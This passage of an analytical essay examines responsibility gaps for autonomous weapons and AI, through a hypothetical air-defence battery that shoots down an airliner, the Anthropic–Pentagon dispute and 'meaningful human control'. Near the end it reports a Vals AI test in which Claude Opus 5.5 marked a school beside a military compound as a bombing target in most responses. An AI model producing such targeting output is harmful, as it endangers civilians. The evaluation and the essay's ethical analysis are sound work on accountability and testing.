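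The air-defence battery falls well short of the machine Sparrow describes. Its classifier has no goals and no reasons for what it does, and Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons still resemble long-range weapons that may go astray. So by his account, the commander is responsible for the airliner, as he would be for a stray shell. The operator's position is less clear. Sparrow asks whether a fighter pilot is responsible for shooting at an aircraft that the pilot's software wrongly marked as a foe. He leaves the question open, but the example shows that keeping a human in the loop would not remove his worry if that person has to rely on the software.

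### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow were both concerned mainly with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the gap in blame is only one of four responsibility gaps, each with its own causes. Some of these causes existed long before machines that learn.

They call the absence of anyone to blame a *culpability gap*. Their example is a self-driving car, which involves a driver, a carmaker, two software suppliers, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. If the car crashes, each may honestly say that they could not have predicted or prevented it. Large bureaucracies already produced such cases, and software that is hard to predict and understand produces more. Clear standards of care would narrow this gap. If a rule required every commander to have the classifier's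 figures recalculated for local air traffic, a commander who didn't do so would have no excuse.

A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis, and the battery's operator could say little more than that the screen showed 95 per cent. Software that shows the reasons for its output would help, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people also need occasions and incentives to ask one another for reasons, since engineers, for instance, may never discuss with colleagues what a system is for.

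Officials also owe the public explanations, and when they can't give them, the result is a *public accountability gap*. Outsourcing often causes this gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in software that American states used to allocate welfare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry into the airliner would face the same obstacle if the air-defence firm treated its tests as a trade secret. A purchase contract that gave investigators access to the tests would remove the obstacle without improving the classifier.

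The *active responsibility gap* concerns the duties people have before anything goes wrong. Some people don't realise they have such duties, like a manager who believes the harmful effects of her product are not her concern. Others know their duties but lack the training or strength of character to fulfil them, like soldiers whose superiors press them to use a new weapon unlawfully. Better training would help in both cases, and soldiers who refuse would also need protection.

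Because the gaps have different causes, fixing one can leave the others open. A law that made the firm pay for every death would not help the operator explain what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore want engineers and organisations to design the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control.

### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), describes a different mismatch, which he calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but no one deserves punishment. He argues that people look for a culprit when someone gets hurt, so as robots take over more work and cause more harm, people will want to punish the robots or the firms and programmers behind them, though none of these may deserve it.

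The claim about what people want rests on several kinds of evidence. Anthropologists have found punishment in all human societies, and in experiments people will make themselves worse off to punish those who break a group's rules. Studies by Carlsmith and Darley suggest that people fit the punishment to how wrong the act was and how much the offender was to blame, rather than to what would deter others.

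Danaher distinguishes this gap from the lack of anyone who must pay compensation. Lawmakers can deal with the lack of compensation by making manufacturers pay without proof of fault or by setting up an insurance fund, but neither measure provides someone who deserves to suffer. For Danaher, that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If an engineer was partly to blame for a death but was merely careless, there would still be a retribution gap.

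He does not conclude that people should stop using robots, and he describes his own argument as an "awkward dance" between psychology and ethics. People's desire to punish someone does not show that anyone ought to be punished. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) attacks the argument at this point with a debunking argument, which explains where the intuitions behind it come from in a way that gives us no reason to think they are true. Even if this debunking argument succeeds, many people will still want to punish someone and may settle on a scapegoat, a danger that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also mention.

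### Was somebody careless, or was it an accident?

The 2025 handbook chapter argues that learning machines need not create a gap in blame. It uses the case of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter treats a commander who uses an autonomous weapon, or the owner of a self-driving car, in the same way. Neither can predict a particular accident, but both know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen.

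In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) reject a similar argument on the grounds that knowing of a risk does not make a person responsible for what happens. Their example is a tourist who knows that criminals might rob him but isn't responsible if they do. This is a weak counterexample, because the tourist risks only his own safety and the robbers are plainly to blame. A better one is a healthy, careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a parked van. She knew that driving sometimes kills people, yet hardly anyone would blame her, because the risk she took was reasonable. If the driver with epilepsy is to blame, it is because the risk she took was unreasonable.

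So the chapter's reply works when someone took an unreasonable risk, like the commander who put the battery beside an air route and never asked what the 95 per cent meant. It doesn't obviously apply to someone who buys a self-driving car that crashes less often than human drivers do. Even on the chapter's account, a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Other philosophers call the remaining cases accidents. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is to blame. Society accepts this if engineers have taken all reasonable precautions. For weapons and other machines, Simpson and Müller require that the technology reduce the total risk, keep the risk to each person as small as possible, and fail as rarely as is technically feasible. If a machine that meets these conditions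 still kills someone, they find it acceptable that nobody is to blame. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Sebastian Köhler similarly compares such machines to trained animals and treats the hard cases as accidents.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp hold that a death counts as an accident if the machine's risk is below the level that society tolerates. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is still responsible when he does something wrong. But that employee has done something wrong, and the dispute is about deaths in which nobody has. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a stronger objection, to Simpson and Müller. They accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and tolerable, but say that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges. Until someone does, a firm can call a death an accident when poor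 testing caused it. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the word "accident", but not to think that the gap is permanent, since it should become easier to tell negligence from bad luck as standards develop.

Sparrow stipulates that the machine in his example killed the prisoners on purpose, so the massacre is not an accident of this kind. Comparing a machine to a bridge is reasonable for a classifier that mistakes an airliner for a bomber, but it will not be enough if engineers ever build a machine that kills on purpose.

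Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a moral gap. As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarise his 2021 argument, the ways people hold one another responsible are dynamic and flexible enough to deal with new technology. This is plausible for explanations but less so for blame. After the first death involving a surgical robot, a hospital can work out who should explain it to the family even if no existing rule assigns that task. But if everyone involved took reasonable care, a new custom of blaming commanders would only create scapegoats. People can, however, give commanders new duties in advance and then fairly blame those who neglect them. Tigard's reply therefore works better for later deaths than for the first ones, which happen before anyone has worked out what the duties should be.

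### Would a gap be bad?

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke report that Peter Königs finds it unclear when, if ever, responsibility gaps occur and why they would matter morally. Anyone who worries about these gaps then has to say what would be lost if no one were responsible. The handbook chapter considers two possible losses, prevention and respect for the victim.

Punishment discourages people from causing the same harm again. According to the chapter, when a machine causes the harm, a programmer may be able to correct the fault, and then nobody needs to be punished. But someone must have a reason to pay for the correction. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can count on a good excuse have less incentive to be careful. A law that made the firm pay for every wrongful death could give it that incentive whether or not anyone was to blame, so the need to prevent more deaths is not, by itself,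 a strong reason to fear cases in which no one is to blame.

Punishment also affirms that the victim mattered. A funeral does this too, as the chapter points out, but it is held by the mourners, who never doubted it. If an army has shot down an airliner, a funeral does not give the families the army's acknowledgement that the victims mattered.

Sparrow's strongest argument is that people owe even their enemies in war at least this acknowledgement, that someone accepts responsibility for killing them. Otherwise, he writes, they treat the enemy like vermin. He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to learn who is responsible and what that person's reasons were, which compensation alone would not tell them.

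However, someone can meet this demand without being to blame. On Baum and colleagues' view, even a blameless commander must answer for the airliner. He could tell the families why he put the battery there, why he allowed only 20 seconds and what he knew about the tests, but not why their relatives' aircraft was chosen, because he did not choose it. An artillery officer whose shell lands on the wrong house cannot explain why it hit that house either, yet Sparrow is willing to hold him responsible.

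So a machine can cause a death for which nobody deserves blame, though somebody may still owe the victims an answer. An answer would not satisfy relatives who want someone punished, but it would give them more than money if the army had decided beforehand who must answer and had kept the records that person would need.

### Where the debate stands in 2025 and 2026

Recent work differs on whether the responsibility gap is real. The 2025 chapter concludes that there need not be one, and that a gap would not necessarily be a moral problem. Longo (2026) treats responsibility gaps as real and pressing in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms that work with human operators in disasters. He thinks they arise in the connections between what operators see on their screens, how organisations divide up the work, and what the law and the public expect.

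For example, a law may require human oversight, and an emergency service may comply by adding a prompt that the operator has to confirm. She is then formally responsible for whatever she confirms, but may have no practical way to interrupt the system or disagree with it. Longo warns that unless organisations explicitly assign responsibility to particular roles, blame tends to fall on the operator closest to the system.

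These two positions can be combined because they address different questions. The chapter is about whether anyone is a fitting candidate for punishment, while Longo is concerned with whether organisations leave people able to understand, challenge and answer for what a system does. A commander could be a fair target of blame for the airliner even if his operator had no real chance to prevent its destruction and the ministry could not explain it. The evidence therefore fits several separate problems, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci proposed, better than Matthias's single gap. Some of these problems do not depend on machine learning, since an operator with 20 seconds and a confirmation prompt would be no better placed if engineers had written every rule by hand.

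## What are designers, companies and commanders responsible for?

Most of the people who contributed to the airliner's destruction were not at the controls that evening. The engineers had finished their work months earlier, the company had sold the system, and the commander may have been asleep. Each one's responsibility depends on what they could foresee and what they could still have changed.

### What engineers can foresee

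Engineers who train a classifier usually can't tell how it will label a particular aircraft, but they can estimate how often it will be wrong. Suppose it labels one in every 100,000 harmless aircraft as hostile. An army buys 50 batteries, and each tracks 200 civil aircraft a day. Over a year the batteries will wrongly mark about 36 aircraft as hostile. If operators veto nine out of ten of the resulting launches, the army will shoot down three or four airliners a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of shooting down none in a year is less than 3 per cent.

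Anyone who has done this calculation and still releases the system has chosen to accept those deaths in order to protect whatever the batteries defend. The choice might be right, for instance if crews with older equipment would have shot down ten airliners a year, but it is still a choice made by people who had far more than 20 seconds to think.

Swoboda (2017) defends a similar view against Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapon Systems – An Alleged Responsibility Gap*. He argues that the programmer still controls when and how a weapon learns from experience, and can predict its "non-local" behaviour, which is roughly what it will tend to do across many situations rather than in one. The programmers of a chess computer can't predict its next move, or they would play as well as it does, but they can predict that it will beat nearly everyone. Swoboda thinks this kind of control and foresight is enough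 to hold a weapon's programmer responsible. He also argues that using such weapons should save lives if they mistake civilians for targets less often than soldiers do, though he urges caution because of dangers such as hacking.

His point about learning is a good reply to Matthias. In the version of the airliner case where the battery went on learning, the engineers could have switched the learning off, or required someone to test each new version before it could fire. But once the army runs the system, the commander or a maintenance contractor may have that control instead.

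A more serious limit on prediction is that an error rate holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Aircraft, weather and enemy tactics vary in ways that a chessboard does not. Even in familiar conditions, it takes a great deal of testing to show that an error rate is very low. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* harmless aircraft, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they need to test the classifier on about 300,000 harmless aircraft without a single mistake.

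The engineers are aware that they don't know the error rate outside the tested conditions, so they have a duty to tell the army where the figure applies, and perhaps to stop the software from classifying anything elsewhere.

A warning makes the buyer more responsible for misuse, but it doesn't always clear the seller. If the firm told the army never to put the battery near a civil air route, a commander who read the warning and did so anyway can't plead ignorance. But if the firm knew that its customers wanted the battery to defend capital cities, all of which have airports, it foresaw the misuse as clearly as it foresaw the errors. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells a hammer isn't to blame for a murder committed with it unless he knew what the customer planned.

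### What a commander controls

The commander chose the place and the time limit, so he can't claim to have been as far from the events as the engineers were. Sparrow's doubt was whether anyone controls a weapon that chooses its own targets. In 2019 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied with a deliberately strict definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order he can give such that:

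1. if he gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
2. if he did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Himmelreich imagines a commander who sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It loses contact and bombs something. The commander did not control that particular bombing, since in slightly different circumstances the weapon would have picked another target or none. But he did control whether a weapon that might bomb something went out at all, a broader outcome that Himmelreich calls probabilistic. Without his order there would have been no risk, so he must answer for imposing it.

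He supports this with two examples. In the first, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would acquit him for that reason. The killer wants someone dead and a commander may not, so the second example is about a mountain-rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the risks. The climber and a ranger die. The commander wanted them to survive and may have done nothing wrong, but people can still demand to know why she took the risk. Whether a commander also deserves blame depends on the evidence he had, the duties of his post, and whether he was negligent or reckless.

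Himmelreich's argument applies only if the commander has a real choice about whether to use the weapon and can foresee that it may hit the wrong target. Himmelreich thinks commanders will usually meet the second condition, because everyone knows that neither soldiers nor machines are perfect at telling targets apart, and armies test weapons before they use them.

He also assumes that no two commanders have authority over the same area. Suppose that a general would have put the battery in the same place if the commander had refused. The airliner would then have been in danger either way, so the commander's order fails the second part of the definition. Yet "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse, as Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones suggests. Himmelreich can accept this because he offers his definition as only one way of having control, so meeting it can help to show that a commander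 is responsible, but failing it doesn't show that he isn't.

A harder objection is that the commander seems responsible for the deaths and not just for the risk. Himmelreich points out that three claims cannot all be true: the commander did not control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for that bombing. He rejects the third. On his view, if two commanders put identical batteries beside equally busy air routes and only one battery destroys an airliner, both are responsible for the same thing. The families would find this hard to accept. Other philosophers hold that people can be responsible for a harm they no longer controlled if it traces back to a decision they did control, as in the case of the driver with epilepsy. That is closer to how people ordinarily judge. Still, an army that took Himmelreich's view seriously would also investigate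 the commander whose battery did not destroy an airliner.

Himmelreich compares the weapon to a soldier under the commander's orders, and US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. The comparison is imperfect. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a human subordinate whether he understands why an instruction matters, and that subordinates also learn much of what their superiors want through training. Neither method is reliable with an AI agent, so the person in charge has to spell out his plans and values in advance. For example, a commander who relies on software near an airport has to check that somebody has planned for airliners, which a human gunner would hardly need to be told to expect.

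Software can also make it easier for a commander to forget that the decision was his. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) calls this a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and approval procedures come between the leader and the killing, so that he experiences it as technically authorised rather than as something he did. It proposes insisting on commanders' own responsibility, not banning military AI. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (2024) also considers it sound in theory to hold commanders responsible, but raises significant concerns about doing so in practice.

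Himmelreich's reasoning also applies to those who deploy AI outside the armed forces. A hospital that can adjust a program like Matthias's cancer detector doesn't know which patients will get false alarms or have tumours missed, but it must answer for the setting it chooses.

### Hundreds of people and one airliner

Hundreds of people may have worked on the battery, and most of them could truthfully say that their part made little difference. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it also arises without AI. Merel Ekelhof studied how an air force attacks a military base with an F-16 and satellite-guided bombs. Other staff plan the mission and approve the target before take-off, and a computer suggests when to release the bombs. The pilot mainly flies the aircraft to where the bombs can reach the target.

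A complete record of who did what would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose ten teams at the air-defence firm each skipped one safety check, each with a one-in-five chance of revealing the fault in the classifier. Every team can truthfully say that its check would probably have missed the fault. Together, though, the ten checks would have had about a nine-in-ten chance of catching it.

Derek Parfit discussed an extreme version of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Unlike the torturers, the engineers meant no harm, so what they knew about one another matters more. An engineer who skips a check takes a small risk if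 she believes that nine other teams are doing theirs, but if she knows that everyone is skipping them, she is helping to abolish the safety procedure. The managers have even less excuse, because it was their job to know about all ten teams.

Baum and colleagues suggest looking for the people responsible in different places depending on whether the failure was one of specification, translation, compliance or inspection. For the battery, this might mean asking whether the commander forgot to rule out aircraft on the air route, whether the engineers turned his instruction into the wrong settings, whether the software broke a correct rule, or whether nobody read the records of earlier near misses. Several of these may have happened at once.

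### Why blame does not run out

An engineer who faked a test result and a commander who ignored a warning can each be fully to blame for the same deaths. If blame were a fixed amount to be divided among those at fault, a murderer could halve his guilt by recruiting an accomplice, and a firm could make its staff less guilty by hiring more people. Baum and colleagues' remark that responsibility is not a pie was about answerability, but it seems to hold for blame too.

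They need not be equally to blame. A technician who mislabelled a few training records surely deserves less blame than a manager who hid the test results. She deserves less because she knew less and could do less to prevent harm, not because the manager's blame reduces hers.

Courts have to divide damages, so they assign shares of fault. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver. These shares determine how much each party pays, but they don't measure guilt.

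### Accepting responsibility without fault

If everyone took reasonable care, there may be no blame to assign. Three proposals would still give the victims somebody who takes responsibility.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a president or general sign a "blank check" before the army uses autonomous weapons. She would agree to take the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, even if only this agreement connects her to it. Like a ship's captain, she would accept this responsibility as a condition of holding her office, in return for its prestige. They argue that if nobody is willing to sign, the army should not use the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons, and they suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign.

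The threat of punishment would give the signatory a strong reason to insist on thorough tests. But consent does not make punishment deserved. If a mother offered to serve her son's prison sentence and a court agreed, it would still be locking up the wrong person. An officer who had to sign or give up her career also might not be consenting freely. If she signed without asking how often the weapon fails, the blank check would add little, because she would already deserve blame for recklessness. If she was careful, the families would see a blameless person punished. Champagne and Tonkens concede that victims may not always be satisfied, but think that some fair retribution is better than none.

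Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that people can take responsibility at will, by declaring that they do. He compares this to consent. Saying "you may borrow my car" changes what the other person is allowed to do. Kiener rejects Champagne and Tonkens's idea of taking on blame and punishment, and argues that people can instead make themselves answerable, before or after the harm happens. The commander could tell the families after the crash that he will answer for it, and they would then have a right to hear his reasons.

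The declaration gives the families someone who owes them an explanation, which blame alone might not, but it doesn't give them anyone who deserves their anger. It is also worth little if the person who makes it can't explain what happened. A press officer, for example, could volunteer without knowing why the operator had only 20 seconds. The main weakness is that nobody might volunteer. The later account by Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, avoids this problem because the person in charge must answer whether she wants to or not.

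Trystan Goetze, also writing in 2022, argues that computing professionals are morally entangled with what their systems do, and should take responsibility for the harm even when they are not at fault. In an example from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. People would try to comfort him, but they would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander did. An engineer whose classifier picked out the airliner might likewise owe the families more than a stranger would, such as an apology and help in finding out what went wrong.

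The families might value this more than an official statement, since it would come from people who built the battery that killed their relatives. But hundreds of people built it, whereas the driver was alone at the wheel, and it is hard to say whether the entanglement extends to someone who only labelled a few radar images. The families also can't make anyone feel remorse. Kiener's proposal seems the most useful of the three to them, provided that the person who comes forward made some of the decisions. None of the proposals identifies a guilty person, nor should it if nobody is guilty.

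### Does the maker of a general-purpose model answer for its military use?

The air-defence firm knew that its product was for shooting down aircraft. The developer of a general-purpose model sells much the same product to students, banks and armies, but it is arguably more responsible for a war than a steelworks, which has no further involvement once it delivers its steel. An AI company can know which army is using its model, negotiate what the army may do with it, and keep changing the model afterwards.

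The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about such terms. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that Pentagon staff used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's software, mostly to sort large amounts of intelligence. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account of what followed. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology in work for the department.

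Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for them, in the words of its chief executive, Dario Amodei (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). A source close to the company added that these systems behave unpredictably in new situations, which could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation. According to Her Campus' *Automized Killings*, Amodei also wrote that making operational decisions is the role of the military, not private companies.

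The Pentagon says it should be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. In a court filing reported by Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*, the government argued that the company might disable or alter its model during a war if it thought someone was crossing its red lines.

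The Pentagon denied wanting to build such weapons, and Shah's source said that Anthropic was not accusing it of planning to. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set the limit. The Pentagon has a point, since soldiers could die if a supplier switched off their software in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. But whoever has the final say over how the military uses a model also bears more responsibility for that use. If the Pentagon may use Claude for any lawful purpose, it can't later blame Anthropic for allowing a particular use. Anthropic would still have to explain why it supplied a model for uses it considered unsafe.

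The courts have not settled the matter. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel one by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government wanted the full court to refuse. These cases concern procurement law and free speech, so even a final ruling would not settle who is responsible for a death.

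A company that refuses a customer's terms may not prevent the use it objects to. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the US Department of Defense was about to move its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Refusing keeps a company from contributing, but whether it protects anyone depends on what the other suppliers allow. OpenAI, one of those suppliers, has a similar limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its defence contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems".

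A ban on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision support, where AI advises the people who choose targets. Dawn mentions allegations that the US military used Claude to identify targets for bombing in Iran. If they are true, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons might not have applied, and the company would have to answer for supplying a model that could suggest the wrong target. Rules that Anthropic announced on 8 October 2026 go further and bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control.

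Rules don't determine how a model will respond to a request. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, published in November 2026. When asked plainly to mark military targets in computer-generated drone images, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one in 71 per cent of its responses. The researchers also used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of its responses, while the three OpenAI models tested never did. US missiles reportedly hit that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, but the test doesn't show that any AI system helped choose it as a target.

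Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. Results from one site can't establish a general error rate for targeting, but they do show the company that the model can make this mistake repeatedly and that some customers may get such answers regardless of the rules. If the model later helps someone pick out a school as a target, Anthropic will be in much the same position as the engineers who knew how often their classifier was wrong. It could not have predicted which school, but it would have to explain what it did after learning of the risk.

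## What control must an operator have to be responsible?

An operator can have a veto button and still control nothing that matters. If the wire behind the button had been broken, the operator of the air-defence battery could not have saved anyone by pressing it. In the airliner case the wire worked, and pressing the button would have stopped the missile. But she had no way to tell an airliner from a bomber, so she controlled whether the missile flew but not whether it flew at the right kind of aircraft.

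In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agree with earlier critics that a human whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on" is not really in control, and they try to work out what else control requires. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no definition that everyone accepts.

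### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the theory of responsibility for ordinary actions that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This requires that the mechanism that led to the action, such as her deliberation, respond to reasons and be her own.

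A mechanism responds to reasons if it would lead a person to act differently in enough of the situations where they had strong reason to. For example, a man with agoraphobia sees an injured person in the street. He knows he should help and could do so safely, but his phobia keeps him indoors. If it would keep him there however badly the person was hurt, he has an excuse.

A mechanism is an operator's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do that, she must see, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of those effects. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random mechanism, so she can't blame the coin for the outcome.

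Neither condition requires that she could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's story, Jones acts on his own deliberation and Black never steps in, so Jones has guidance control even though he could not have avoided the action.

By this test the operator seems responsible for her silence. Nobody had drugged or brainwashed her, and she would have used the veto if she had seen a good reason to, but none reached her. The fault lay in the equipment between her and the aircraft, so examining only her mind would not reveal it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore count the equipment as part of the mechanism, and apply versions of Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to the people and machines together.

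### Tracking and tracing

They call their version of the first condition "tracking". A system tracks something when its behaviour would change if that thing changed, as a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system must track the relevant facts, so that it would register children at a target if, and only if, they were there. It must also track the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change.

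A system can give good results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the program was relying on the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

"Tracing" is their version of the ownership condition. It requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly blame her for those effects.

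The same person must understand both what a system can do and that they are responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, because they lack training, overestimate what the weapon can do. The weapon is therefore not under meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

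The name comes from the idea that responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision, as with the driver who has epilepsy. Van den Hoven had earlier applied the idea to pilots. A pilot whose software leaves him no way to avoid a collision may be responsible if he could have found this out before take-off but did not check. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. By the same reasoning, the battery's operator should have asked before her shift what the 95 per cent meant. She would have an excuse if the firm kept the answer secret, or if nothing in her training gave her reason to doubt the figure.

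Neither condition requires a human to approve each attack. A commander could in principle keep control by deciding in advance where and when a weapon may operate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that current procedures ensure this, because commanders may not understand the weapons well enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who says that before sending out an autonomous drone, a general would have to assess, among other things, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, whether her staff could switch the drone off immediately, and how well its operators are trained.

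### The battery, one change at a time

As first described, the battery fails the tracking condition. The commander wants to shoot down attackers and spare everyone else, but once the screen showed 95 per cent, the operator would have stayed silent whether the aircraft was a bomber or an airliner. It also fails the tracing condition if the engineers knew the figure would mislead but thought this was the army's concern, and if the commander accepted responsibility but trusted the figure.

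If the operator had the same screen but ten minutes instead of 20 seconds, she could think about the number for longer, but it would still be the same for both kinds of aircraft. The extra time would help only if she could use it to learn something more, for example by telephoning air traffic control.

Now suppose she has 20 seconds again, but also a second radar display that shows height, speed and course. An airliner descending steadily towards an airport looks different from most attackers, so what she sees now depends on what the aircraft is. Whether the battery fires can also depend on this, provided she can read the display in time and the second radar is independent. If a single faulty signal fed both displays, they would agree even when they were wrong. She must also know what to do when the radar suggests an airliner but the screen still shows 95 per cent, because if she trusts the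 screen, she will let the missile launch.

A clear rule could help even with the original screen, if the screen shows where each aircraft is. The commander might order her to veto every launch against an aircraft on the civil air route. That would have saved the airliner, but the battery would be responding to where an aircraft is rather than what it is, so a bomber on the same route would get through. The rule would still track one of the commander's reasons if he had decided he would rather miss a bomber than kill passengers.

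The rule may help more with tracing, because whoever writes it has to think about what the classifier gets wrong and take responsibility for choosing between two dangers. This benefit disappears if someone copies the rule from another base without knowing why it exists.

A battery that combines the changes does much better and plausibly meets both conditions. The operator has a second radar, two minutes to read it, and an order to veto the launch unless both sources indicate an attacker. The commander knows how often each source is wrong and accepts that he must answer for the arrangement. If the second radar clearly showed an airliner and the operator allowed the launch anyway, it would be fair to blame her.

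The commander could also move the battery away from the air route. A system in simpler surroundings has fewer differences to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest keeping self-driving cars and cyclists in separate lanes if the cars can't deal with cyclists safely.

The two conditions apply to the whole system, however, and tracing requires only one person to understand that system. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even if its operator has very little control. To be responsible for a launch, she needs information that lets her tell the relevant aircraft apart, enough time to use it, and a working veto that she can use without fear of punishment.

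### Whose reasons, and how reliably?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say a system must track human reasons, but they do not specify whose. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the traffic laws rather than its driver's personal interpretation of them. They also accept that a weapon used for a crime can be under meaningful human control. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon he knows can't comply with the laws of war, the weapon tracks his reasons, even though they are bad. This seems right, because he is plainly to blame.

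Baum and colleagues report Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that a system should track the reasons people ought to act on, not the reasons that motivate them. This view is attractive, but it makes the case of the criminal commander harder to explain. His weapon ignores the reasons he ought to act on, so it would not be under meaningful human control, even though he is clearly responsible for what it does.

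Veluwenkamp himself raises another difficulty. Some reasons, such as the reason to prevent needless deaths, may apply to everybody, so a system that tracks them does not track any particular person's reasons. Baum and colleagues reply that a person's role makes certain reasons their own. A commander's post, for example, gives him a special reason to protect the air traffic in his sector. That helps, but his post also gives him a reason to let no bomber through, and someone still has to decide which reason matters more.

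Measuring how well a system tracks anything is also difficult. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, but whether a system meets it depends on what they count. A classifier could be right about 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and 95 per cent of harmless ones, yet wrong about nearly every aircraft it flags beside the air route, because so few aircraft there are hostile. The operator needs to know how often the flags are wrong, because she decides only about flagged aircraft.

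A ministry might also meet the conditions only on paper. It could give every commander a half-day course, have him sign a form, and declare that he can now understand the classifier. Longo warns that organisations tend to turn principles such as meaningful human control into audit trails and checklists, which may show control on paper without supporting anyone's judgement. Baum and colleagues call a similar danger "oversight theatre".

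The definition of tracking suggests a better check than a form. Inspectors could feed simulated airliners and bombers into the battery during ordinary shifts, without warning the crew, and count how often the crew would have fired at each. If the two rates were similar, the battery would fail the check, even if its paperwork was in order. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, since the inspectors could test only the situations they had thought of.

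### Control gaps

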